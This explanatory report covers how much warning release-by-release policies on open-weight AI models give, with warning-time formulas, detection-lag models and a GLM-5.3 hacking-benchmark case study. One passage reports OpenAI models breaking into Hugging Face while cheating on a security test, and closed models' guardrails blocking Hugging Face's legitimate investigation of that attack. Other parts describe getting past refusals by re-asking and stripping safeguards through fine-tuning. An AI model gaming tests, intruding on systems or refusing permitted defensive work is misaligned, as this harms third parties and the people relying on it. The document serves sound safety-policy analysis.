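# How much warning a release-by-release policy on open-weight AI models gives: step size, release frequency and the precision of testing

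## What is a release-by-release policy, and what counts as warning?

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets their values by training the model on enormous numbers of examples, and they determine what the model produces for any given input. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users can reach the model only through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Companies that publish such models include Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI in China.

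A hospital can run an open-weight AI model on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone, and researchers can study the model's internal workings. But people disagree about what to do as these models get better at dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some developers and governments say they will decide on each model in turn, with no general ban or general permission, and stop when a model proves too dangerous. This release-by-release policy works only if someone notices the danger before that model is released.

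### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its means of limiting misuse. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), attributes this loss to what users can do with the weights file. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to medical language, but it can also remove its trained refusal of harmful requests. Users can also run the model on hardware the developer has no access to, so the developer can't read their requests or ban them. Finally, they can copy the file. If a hosting site such as Hugging Face deletes its page for a model, the copies already downloaded remain. Mistral distributed one early model, Mixtral 8x7B,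 over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, calls these options "lost permanently" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Its tests show that built-in safeguards do little to slow anyone down. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites research from May 2026 in which removing the safeguards altogether was quick and easy.

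Users also get around the safeguards on closed models, but a closed model's developer can fix the flaw, cut off the account or withdraw the model.

The cost of running a model provides some protection, at least for the very largest models. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that running a model of eight trillion parameters would take about a hundred high-end data-centre chips and $10,000 a day. Eight trillion is roughly his guess at the size of Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Cost provides much less protection for smaller models. Muse Spark Open, the 816-billion-parameter model presented in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), runs on two desktop computers.

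### The policy in its holders' words

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the best-known statement of the policy on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024. "You want to look at it with each release," he said. He was strongly inclined to publish but had not committed to publishing everything. He said Meta would not open a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and the company felt that opening it would be irresponsible.

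The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what such a change might look like. Zuckerberg found that hard to answer in the abstract and suggested asking instead whether the model showed behaviour that Meta could not mitigate. Patel pointed out that anyone with the weights can remove a mitigation made by fine-tuning, and asked what Meta would do about a model that could look at a Petri dish and explain why a smallpox sample had failed to grow. Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try to remove the safeguards. But he argued that one institution holding far stronger AI than everyone else could be as dangerous as AI being widespread, and that widely shared AI would make the systems attackers target more secure. He was less sure that this balance would hold for biological weapons. He never named a threshold, so nobody outside Meta could have told in 2024 how close a model was to being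 held back.

A government report from NTIA reached a similar policy in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor for risks but not to restrict the weights of systems then available. Under the full report's monitoring plan, officials would choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator, and prepare responses that could go as far as restricting access to weights. NTIA also argued against acting early because a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge whether it was justified.

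Two admissions in the report weaken that argument. The government then lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. And evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after AI models with those capabilities" had been developed or released. The policy can still work if that evidence arises before the model is released, but if it arises afterward, the policy has already failed for that model.

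Lambert, who does not run a company that publishes frontier models, holds a version of the same view. He notes that people raised similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that the alarm faded both times. He wants fears about open models to stay tied to specific capabilities, though he concedes that hacking ability may turn out to be a real red line.

Meta's position has shifted several times since 2024. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", Fortune (2025) reported. Early in 2026 Meta seemed to abandon open models for proprietary ones, according to TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto*. In August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promised to resume publishing some models. He also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether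 each release meets them.

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. It said the model met the release thresholds in its own framework and that a full evaluation report would follow "soon", so the weights came out before the report. The stronger Muse Wonder stays closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. Meta now has written thresholds and a board to check them, which it lacked in 2024, but it still sets the thresholds itself.

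The US government has adopted a looser policy. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House showed companies the testing framework on 4 August and that American open-weight models are exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Citing American press reports, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that exempt models might still face review later if their capabilities advanced sharply. Someone would have to notice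 that advance first, and the review as described gives officials no early access to the models in which it would occur. Restrictions on Chinese open models are a separate dispute and were still under negotiation when Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) appeared.

### A running case

A made-up case shows how several quantities together determine whether such a policy gives enough notice. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model every three months, on the first of the month, and experts can place each model's true hacking ability on a points scale. The January model is at 70, the April model at 80, the July model at 90 and the October model at 100. Independent testers start work on release day and publish their results two months later.

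| Term | Meaning | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | The capability level at which publishing the weights would add more risk of serious misuse than is acceptable | 100 points |
| Capability step | The difference in dangerous capability between one release and the next | 10 points |
| Release interval | The time between one release and the next | 3 months |
| Resolution | The smallest difference in dangerous capability that a test can reliably detect | 5 points |
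| Elicitation shortfall | The amount by which a test understates what a capable user could get from the model | 5 points |
| Safety margin | The distance below the danger threshold at which testers set the alarm | 20 points, so the alarm sounds at 80 |
| Evaluation delay | The time from a model's release to the publication of test results on it | 2 months |
| Warning time | The time between the first reliable sign that a dangerous open-weight model is coming and the day its weights are public | 1 month |
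| Response time | The time that defenders and decision-makers need to act on a warning | Depends on the action |

The April model has a true ability of 80 but scores 75, because the testers get slightly less out of it than a skilled attacker would. That score is too low to trigger the alarm. The July model scores 85, five points over the alarm line and just enough for this test to detect, and the testers publish the result on 1 September. The next model reaches the danger threshold and becomes available for anyone to download on 1 October, so the warning time is one month.

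Suppose instead that the test can resolve only ten points, not five. Nobody can then be confident that the July model, which scored 85, is really above 80. The first reliable alarm comes from the October model itself, on 1 December, two months after its weights became public and three months later than with the finer test.

The danger threshold is the hardest of these quantities to set, because it does not depend on the model alone. NTIA wants officials to look at marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add to what people can already do with other technology, including closed models. Better-defended networks would raise the threshold. A model may cross it without doing anything new if it makes an old attack affordable for people who could not afford it before.

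### Where a warning can come from

The most direct source of warning is a test of the model about to be released. In the running case, a developer that tested its October model in September would get a score of 95, far over the alarm line, while the weights were still private. But such results tend to arrive shortly before the planned launch, and their accuracy depends on how hard the developer tries to draw out the model's full ability. Outsiders can also test the model before its weights are published if the developer first offers hosted access, which means use of the model through its own service. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and set 27 July for the weights. Independent evaluators had ranked the model before that date, but AISI planned to run its own tests only once the weights were out.

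Closed models give earlier warning because the best of them have so far reached each level of capability before open-weight models. The open–closed lag is the number of months between the two. NTIA calls this lag the "policymaking runway" and recommends that the government measure it; AISI put it at four to seven months for hacking skills in mid-2026. A dangerous closed model is a sign that any open-weight developer may reach the same capability, but officials can't tell from it which developer will or when. The White House review covers only closed models, so it can give officials only this indirect evidence about future open-weight models.

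People can also learn from misuse of models already published. Zuckerberg's 2026 essay relies on such evidence for biological and chemical weapons. He argues that there are few precedents to show how likely these attacks are, and that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. Actual misuse is harder to dispute than a test score, but nobody can withdraw the model involved, so the evidence can inform only decisions about later releases.

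### What a warning is for

One use of a warning is to stop a release, which takes a single decision by the people who hold the weights. A board could make that decision in days. A test result is early enough if it arrives the day before publication, but too late for that model once the weights are out. NTIA makes the same point about government restrictions, which can be most effective only before a capability appears in an open-weight model.

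The other use of warning is to give defenders time to repair software and secure critical systems. AISI values the open–closed lag for this reason. Preparation doesn't require anyone to halt anything, and it keeps some of its value after the weights are out, but it is slow. Lambert asks how much of the most important software people could fix with months of private access to a model like Mythos, and what would never get fixed. Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that engineers can start patching before release. In the running case, one month of warning is enough to cancel the October launch, but it is five months too short if defenders need six.

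The two uses can also conflict, because defenders sometimes want to use the open-weight model. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Uren cites this case in opposing an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models, and in the same article expects such models to be capable of that kind of attack before long. Both points seem right, and a danger threshold that counted only what attackers gain would be too low.

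### Why one developer's stop does not bind the others

Meta's decision to hold back Muse Wonder applies only to Meta. Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Mistral make their own decisions under different governments, and Lambert expects that if the United States stopped building the best open models, another country would take over. Rivals can also build on what is already public. Wang told reporters that he expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and he considers that good.

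The running case changes if there is a second developer, ten points behind the first and on the same three-month schedule. After the September alarm, the first developer keeps its October model private, but the second publishes a 100-point model on 1 January. Unless the second developer also stops, the first developer's decision only delays the release of a 100-point model, giving defenders three more months.

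Getting every developer to stop would require governments to act, and they are also deciding separately. In July 2026 the US government was threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions, chiefly over the copying of American models, while the Chinese government was reportedly considering its own export restrictions on open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control once the weights are published. Zuckerberg opposes any restriction on access to foreign open models. As long as governments decide separately, the warning time that matters to defenders ends when the least cautious capable developer publishes its weights.

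## How do step size, release interval and test error combine into warning time?

The single month of warning in the running case depended on both the developer's release schedule and the tests. A simple mathematical model shows how the warning time changes when the developer releases models more or less often, when progress speeds up, or when the tests improve. Like the running case, it is invented, and its numbers don't describe any real developer.

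### The usable lead

Suppose the dangerous capability of a developer's best model rises at a steady rate g, and the developer publishes its best model every Δ months. Each capability step is then g × Δ. Testers set the alarm a safety margin M below the danger threshold.

Test error uses up part of that margin. The elicitation shortfall, b, lowers every score by the same amount. Scores also scatter at random, because a model that solves a task on one attempt may fail it on the next. Statisticians measure scatter by the standard deviation, σ. If testers trust an alarm only when the score clears the line by z standard deviations, the resolution of their test is zσ. A model's true capability therefore has to be b + zσ above the alarm line before the alarm reliably sounds. Dividing what remains of the margin by the rate of progress gives the usable lead, L:

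L = (M − b − zσ) / g

The arithmetic is easiest in months of progress, where one month of progress is the capability that models gain in a month at the current pace, so g equals 1. With a margin of 6, a shortfall of 2 and a resolution of 1, the usable lead is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 months. The running case has the same lead. Its models gain ten points every three months, so its 20-point margin is six months of progress, and the shortfall and the resolution each subtract a month and a half.

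Capability may rise smoothly inside the laboratory, but outsiders see it only on release days. Warning time is the time from the first release that sets off the alarm to the first release that reaches the danger threshold, so it is always a whole number of release intervals.

Suppose the usable lead begins on 1 March and the trend reaches the danger threshold on 1 June. A developer that releases a model every two months, on 15 March, 15 May and 15 July, sets off the alarm in March and releases a dangerous model in July, which gives four months of warning. If its dates are 15 April and 15 June, the warning is two months. A developer that releases a model every six months, on 15 April and 15 October, gives six months of warning. But if its dates are 15 January and 15 July, there is no warning, because the January model is too weak to set off the alarm and the July model is already dangerous.

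The warning is L rounded either down or up to a whole number of intervals, so it equals L when L is an exact multiple of the interval. The chances in the table assume that the developer's release dates fall at random relative to the trend.

| Release interval | Base case (L = 3 months) | Progress twice as fast (L = 1.5 months) | Elicitation shortfall halved (L = 4 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Always 3 months | 1 or 2 months, equally likely | Always 4 months |
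| 2 months | 2 or 4 months, equally likely | 2 months (75%) or none (25%) | Always 4 months |
| 6 months | 6 months or none, equally likely | 6 months (25%) or none (75%) | 6 months (67%) or none (33%) |

Every cell in a column has the same average, L, so publishing more often makes the warning steadier but no longer on average. In most other kinds of monitoring, people who look less often find out later. Maintenance engineers, for example, work with the time between the first detectable sign that a part is failing and the failure itself. Reliabilityweb's *RCM on condition task interval determination* tells them to inspect at shorter intervals than that and to make sure the time left over is long enough to be useful. A crack in an engine keeps growing between inspections. An unpublished model may keep improving too, but nobody outside the company can download it. Waiting for the next release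 delays both the alarm and the dangerous model by half an interval on average.

The engineers' rule still holds for the worst case. If the release interval is longer than L, the chance of no warning is 1 − L/Δ. To rule that out, the margin must be at least gΔ + b + zσ, one full capability step plus both test errors. In the base case, a developer that publishes every six months would need a margin of nine months of progress instead of six.

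Whether a steady warning is better depends on how long the response takes. A board that can cancel a launch within a week should prefer monthly releases, which always give it three months' warning. Defenders who need six months' warning never get it from monthly releases, but get it half the time from six-monthly ones.

### Results that arrive late

These warning times assume that testers publish their results on release day. If they take d months, the warning shrinks by d. With the running case's two-month evaluation delay, monthly releases in the base case give one month of warning. Six-monthly releases give either four months of warning or an alarm two months after the dangerous model is released. If a developer tests its own model a month before release, d is effectively −1, so there can be a month in which to cancel the release even if no earlier model crossed the alarm line. A later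 section covers how long official testers take.

The same arithmetic can give the margin needed for a given response time. In the running case, defenders need six months to respond and wait two for results, so the model that sets off the alarm must come out at least eight months before the dangerous one. Releases come every three months, so this rounds up to nine months. Adding three months for test error gives a margin of twelve months of progress, or 40 points, which lowers the alarm from 80 points to 60. The January model, with a true ability of 70 and a score of 65, would then set it off, and testers would publish on 1 March, seven months before the October release. The drawback is that people would have to act on a model nine months of progress short of dangerous.

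Some AI companies already set margins in this way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that developers can't run evaluations constantly and describes setting the buffer either in months or in "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's safety framework places its alert line so that a test should catch a model that might reach a critical capability before the next assessment. This commits the company to keeping L longer than the interval between assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that commitment but scores it at only 10% for evaluation frequency, because the framework doesn't explain what the buffer is or how it determines the timing of tests. The reviewers also object to running extra tests only after someone notices a jump, because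 by then the jump may be larger than anyone has prepared for.

### Faster progress and better tests

Doubling the rate of progress halves the usable lead, from 3 months to 1.5, because models cover the same margin and test errors in half the time. A developer that publishes every six months then gives no warning three times out of four. At the original rate of progress, halving the elicitation shortfall lengthens the lead from 3 months to 4. This effect is smaller, but testers can achieve it themselves.

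Testers may also learn of a speed-up too late to adjust the margin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one capability scale and tests how soon its method would detect a sudden acceleration. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress in two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. The method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. In the base case, a doubling cuts the lead to a month and a half, so a dangerous model could be released before anyone confirmed the change.

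Such a doubling may already have happened once. When the same method was applied to real scores, it found a break in the trend at April 2024, after which general capability rose 1.95 times as fast. Because the measure covers general capability, skill in hacking or biology may follow a different trend.

In the base case, progress five times faster than trend would cut the usable lead to 0.6 months, or about 18 days. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes progress at least that fast, sustained for at least three months, as a common danger line for models that automate AI research. A fixed margin would run out long before the three months needed to confirm that a model had crossed that line.

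Warning time also depends on the burden of proof. The formula subtracts zσ because testers wait until they are sure that a model is over the alarm line. If they instead sounded the alarm unless they were sure that the model was below the line, the formula would add zσ. The base case would then give (6 − 2 + 1)/1 = 5 months instead of 3, but there would be more false alarms. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat "the model cannot do this" as a hypothesis that a test has to establish, with a stated maximum success rate and enough attempts to rule out anything higher. Several widely cited findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability rest on too few attempts, so those models would have set off the alarm under the cautious rule.

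### What happens without a margin

Zuckerberg's 2024 statement of the policy contained no margin. A policy that waits for the dangerous capability itself has M = 0. In the base case, its usable lead is 0 − 2 − 1 = −3 months, so the alarm comes about three months late.

Publishing more or less often doesn't change that average, but it changes how many dangerous models people can download by the time the alarm goes off. With monthly releases, the fourth dangerous model sets off the alarm. With six-monthly releases, the first or second does, with equal chances, so the average is one and a half.

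Slower releases also have a drawback here, because each step is larger. The model that sets off the alarm can be up to nine months of progress beyond the danger threshold with six-monthly releases, whereas it is three to four months beyond with monthly releases.

Testing a model before release doesn't make up for a missing margin. A developer that tests in private still gets a score too low by b, so it can clear a dangerous model in good faith and publish it. A margin smaller than b + zσ gives no warning time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for a mechanism to pause AI training, likewise concludes that its own thresholds need a substantial margin for imprecision until the science of testing improves.

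### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that capability rises steadily. If one release jumps by more than the usable part of the margin, it can go straight from below the alarm to past the danger threshold. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that an early sign can be relied on only if the gap between the sign and the danger is large enough, and tests are frequent enough, to catch the sign before the danger arrives. Nobody has a method for predicting the size of that gap, or even whether it exists. Their *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that the early sign and the danger may appear together, for instance because a single improvement in training produces both. More frequent testing would help if the gap is narrow, but not if there is no gap.

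Their argument shows only that a warning cannot be guaranteed, not that warnings are unlikely. If most steps are modest, a margin can work for years and still fail to give warning of one large, dangerous jump.

Repeating a test or adding more tests reduces random error, but it does not reduce the shared error, b, if every tester uses the same tools and misses the same abilities. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. After a project called Naptime gave the model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts, Barnett and Thiergart report. In the base case, a true shortfall of 5 months of progress instead of 2 would reduce the usable lead to zero, while the scores would look just as reassuring. A new technique of that kind also increases what people can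 do with every open-weight model already published, with no new release to serve as a warning.

The formula also covers only one developer. When there are several, the first alarm and the first dangerous model may come from different companies. A newcomer's first open-weight model could already be past the threshold, leaving no earlier models from that company to test. Companies also define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's "High" level for hacking depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm it would add, so a model can meet OpenAI's definition without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

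### A model of detection by chance

So far the shortfall has been a fixed number. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat it as a matter of chance, because a set of tests may or may not include the one that would reveal what a model can do. They place all dangers on a single scale, y, from 0 to 10. A model has a true level of danger, yₜ, which rises as AI improves. Evaluators run many tests along the scale and report the highest level, ŷ, at which the model demonstrates a danger.

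A test-sensitivity function, r(y), represents the quality of the tests. It gives the rate at which tests around level y reveal the danger, ignoring any tests at higher levels. A sensitivity of 2 means that tests reveal the danger an average of twice per unit of the scale. If evaluators have few good tests at some level, r is low there. The model fails every test above its true level because it can't do what those tests require.

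The probability that the highest danger detected is no more than some level y follows from r:

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

The integral is the total sensitivity of all the tests between y and the model's true level. Evaluators report y or less only if they miss the danger at every point in that range, which becomes less likely as the total sensitivity rises. If the sensitivity is a constant, k, the formula reduces to exp(−k(yₜ − y)). The evaluators' estimate then falls short of the truth by about 1/k on average, which is half a unit when k is 2 and two units when k is 0.5.

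Bova and colleagues use this distribution to measure two kinds of failure. Bias is the average difference between the highest danger detected and the true danger. Expected lag is the average time between a model crossing a danger threshold, y*, and evaluators detecting the crossing, counting only detected crossings. Bova and colleagues separately calculate the chance that evaluators never detect the crossing.

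In the paper's main illustration, the danger threshold is 5 and AI becomes one unit more dangerous at each time step. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other, and sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results. The more sensitive tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and the weaker ones after 1.5. The weaker tests miss the crossing just under 10% of the time. That is a respectable result for poor tests, but it depends on the tests working equally well along the whole scale.

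Next they let the sensitivity of both sets drop to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators could not afford to build harder tests. The sharper set misses only about 10% of crossings, but the weaker set now misses 40%. The weaker set's expected lag still falls, from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because it now misses most of the crossings it used to catch late, and the average excludes missed crossings. A testing programme can therefore seem to raise alarms more promptly when it is missing more crossings.

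The effect of weak tests also depends on which levels they cover. If evaluators concentrate on tests above level 6 and neglect lower levels, the expected lag grows by about one step, and estimates for models below the threshold are far too low. With a sensitivity of 0.1 at lower levels, the formula gives an average estimate of only about 1 for a model at level 5. If the tests are weak from level 6 upward and the threshold is above level 6, both sets miss more than 80% of crossings.

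These lags arise when evaluators look for the danger threshold itself, with no margin. Setting the alarm M units lower can turn the lag into a lead. If sensitivity k is constant and progress is continuous, the chance that the alarm sounds before the model reaches the threshold is 1 − exp(−kM), so a 95% chance requires kM to be about 3. The sharper tests need a margin of 1.5 units, and the weaker ones need 6, which is more than the distance from zero to the threshold.

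The model also matches the simple formula on frequent releases. Bova and colleagues assume that repeating an old test on a new AI model gives the same result as before, so only tests between the old capability level and the new one add information. When capability rises from 5 to 7, the chance of missing the crossing is therefore the same whether developers get there in one release or in ten. More releases give more occasions to test but no more independent evidence. However, more releases do show how danger changes as AI improves, and Bova and colleagues warn that sampling few of those changes leaves evaluators open to surprises.

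### Competition, budgets and the model's limits

Bova and colleagues also simulate how tests might deteriorate. Developers pay for good tests at first, then cut back as competition to release sooner intensifies. The early spending keeps estimates close to the real danger for a while. Then models become too capable for the old tests, whose sensitivity collapses just past the threshold, so the crossing will probably go undetected. This pattern is dangerous because people would have grown confident while the estimates were accurate.

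A related set of simulations concerns how to divide a limited testing budget. If evaluators spend it all on dangers close to what current models can do, their underestimates build up, because each new guess about where to look starts from an earlier estimate that was too low. If they spend it all on detecting the threshold, they can't see models approaching it and may mistake the lack of warning signs for safety. The paper recommends splitting the budget between the two. Where past models have proved more dangerous than they first seemed and stronger ones are about to arrive, it suggests that governments consider requiring developers to increase capability in small increments.

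The assumptions are strong. A single scale cannot capture an AI model that is better at hacking but no better at biology, or one that becomes dangerous only because several moderate abilities combine. The warning-time model also assumes no false positives, whereas real evaluators both raise false alarms and miss real dangers. One barrier to good testing, listed in the paper, is that people facing a deadline may dismiss a true alarm as a false one, which would make even a timely detection useless.

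The researchers tried to connect their function to published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models, but concluded that they could not yet infer real sensitivity rates from the results. The figures 0.5, 1.5 and 0.4 therefore illustrate how the quantities relate and are not estimates of how late real tests are.

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulates a new model every three months from 2025 to 2030. He takes the rate of progress from METR's measurements of "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's data, that length doubled about every seven months. Each doubling in task length also roughly doubles the cost of running the task, and simulated evaluators who run short of money drop the hardest tasks first. The danger threshold is a time horizon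 of about two weeks.

The result depends on how evaluators turn test results into a score. If they add up the share of tasks solved, giving harder tasks more weight, a reduced budget delays detection and can prevent it for the whole period. If they fit a curve showing how success declines as tasks get longer, the simulation shows no such delay even under large budget cuts, because results on the easier tasks are enough to estimate the rest of the curve. In the simple formula, b grows as the budget shrinks if evaluators score by weighted share. The comparison favours curve-fitting because the simulated models fail in exactly the smooth pattern the curve assumes, and real models might not.

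### From warning time to protection

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) examines what happens after a warning by modelling a release as a game between attackers and defenders who both use AI. In the game, defenders gain little when everyone gets the new model at once, because both sides speed up. They do better when they have the stronger model to themselves for a time. The ability to write and test patches affects the outcome most, because defenders have more stages to complete than attackers. A warning may therefore be worth less than its length suggests if defenders don't have access to a better model.

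Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the chance that defenders finish in time. A selected group gets the model privately for a window of τ years before public release. Defenders complete their work at an average rate of μ per year, while capable adversaries obtain a comparable model elsewhere at a rate of λ. The window succeeds if defenders finish before either the adversaries or the public get access, which has a probability of:

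μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's illustrative starting values are 2.5 for μ, which means defenders take about five months on average, and 0.95 for λ. If a warning is treated as such a window, defenders have a 42% chance of finishing first with three months' warning and an 18% chance with one month's. These figures are optimistic for a public alarm, because Commey's defenders already have the dangerous model, while people warned by a test result may have only its weaker predecessor.

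Under these values, the release schedules in the base case are no longer equally useful to defenders, even though their average warning is the same. Monthly releases give defenders the 42% chance every time. Six-monthly releases give them a 60% chance when there is a warning, which is half the time, and no chance otherwise, for an average of 30%. The first months of warning improve the odds more than later months do, so getting three months every time is better than a 50% chance of getting six.

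Almost any window can be useless if adversaries can get a substitute from another supplier. In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average and adversaries find a substitute in three months. A year of private access then succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer window can't raise the chance above one in nine.

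## How large are the capability steps between releases?

Real capability steps vary much more than the calculations so far, which set each step equal to the rate of progress multiplied by the release interval. The clearest example from open-weight models is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on one test of attack-writing, although Z.ai had built both models on the same base.

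### The same base model, two months apart

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train it on tasks, often through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every gain to post-training.

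The card gives results on three hacking tests. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of a known software flaw and has to make the program crash. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model can earn up to 16 points of partial credit, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses. ExploitGym gives credit only for arbitrary code execution.

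| Test, as run by Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| ExploitBench (41 flaws, partial credit) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 |
| ExploitGym (869 flaws, two hours each) | 29 solved | 105 solved | 4.0 |
| ExploitGym (869 flaws, six hours each) | 39 solved | 130 solved | 3.7 |

The last column is included because percentages distort the size of a step. A model that already scores 77% can gain at most 23 more percentage points. Odds, meaning successes divided by failures, have no such ceiling. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, bases its capability scale on odds, with 400 points for each tenfold rise. On that scale, the ExploitBench step is about 230 points and the CyberGym step about 80.

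CyberGym may still understate the gain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks are described too vaguely to solve, and suggests that the best models may have solved nearly all the others. Treating 95% as a perfect score raises the multiplier only to 1.9, but the highest achievable score could be lower. Z.ai's card describes the hacking-test settings for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so the older model may have been tested under different ones.

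### Did Z.ai expect it?

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai's own account makes the gain sound like an accidental result of better coding. It lists the result under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability" and says hacking skill "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training.

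Both accounts can be true, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. A buffer overflow, for example, occurs when a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Spotting one may take careful reading, while turning it into a working attack requires corrupting that memory precisely enough to take control. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai added data and practice environments that rewarded finding flaws, but did not intend to double the model's score at exploiting them.

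A gain in exploitation was therefore foreseeable, but its size was a surprise. That surprise is still a problem for a release-by-release policy. Z.ai chose the training tasks, could test the model at any point during training and could compare it with every earlier version. If Z.ai misjudged the size of the gain, a regulator forecasting from published models would probably do worse.

### What other testers measured

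Three government bodies have run ExploitBench on these models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives that model 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put GLM-5.2 at 24% and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 32%. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in October, and that CAISI's result for GLM-5.3 was about 9.8 points out of 16.

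| Tester | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | Pools the credit earned across three revisions of each task |
| CAISI | 21.4% ± 0.9 | – | about 61% | Best of three attempts for GLM-5.3 |
| UK AISI and CAISI | 24% | 32% | – | Preliminary, with a limited set of tests |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21.0% | – | 52.1% | One attempt per task |

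The testers disagree more about each model's score than about the size of the step between models. Z.ai and the Japanese institute each tested both GLM models and found steps of 30 and 31 points. CAISI's two figures suggest a step of about 40 points, but some of that may come from crediting the newer model with its best attempt. CAISI also rewrote the test in different software and switched on a feature that nudges the model. The standard errors are about one point, so chance can't explain a 30-point difference.

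The test software's settings nearly hid this step. In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 3.8%, compared with the 17.5% the institute had recorded for GLM-5.2. The logs showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades its work. The institute changed three settings for how the test software handles the model's reasoning and retested both models. If it had published the first result, the official record would have shown a drop of about 14 points.

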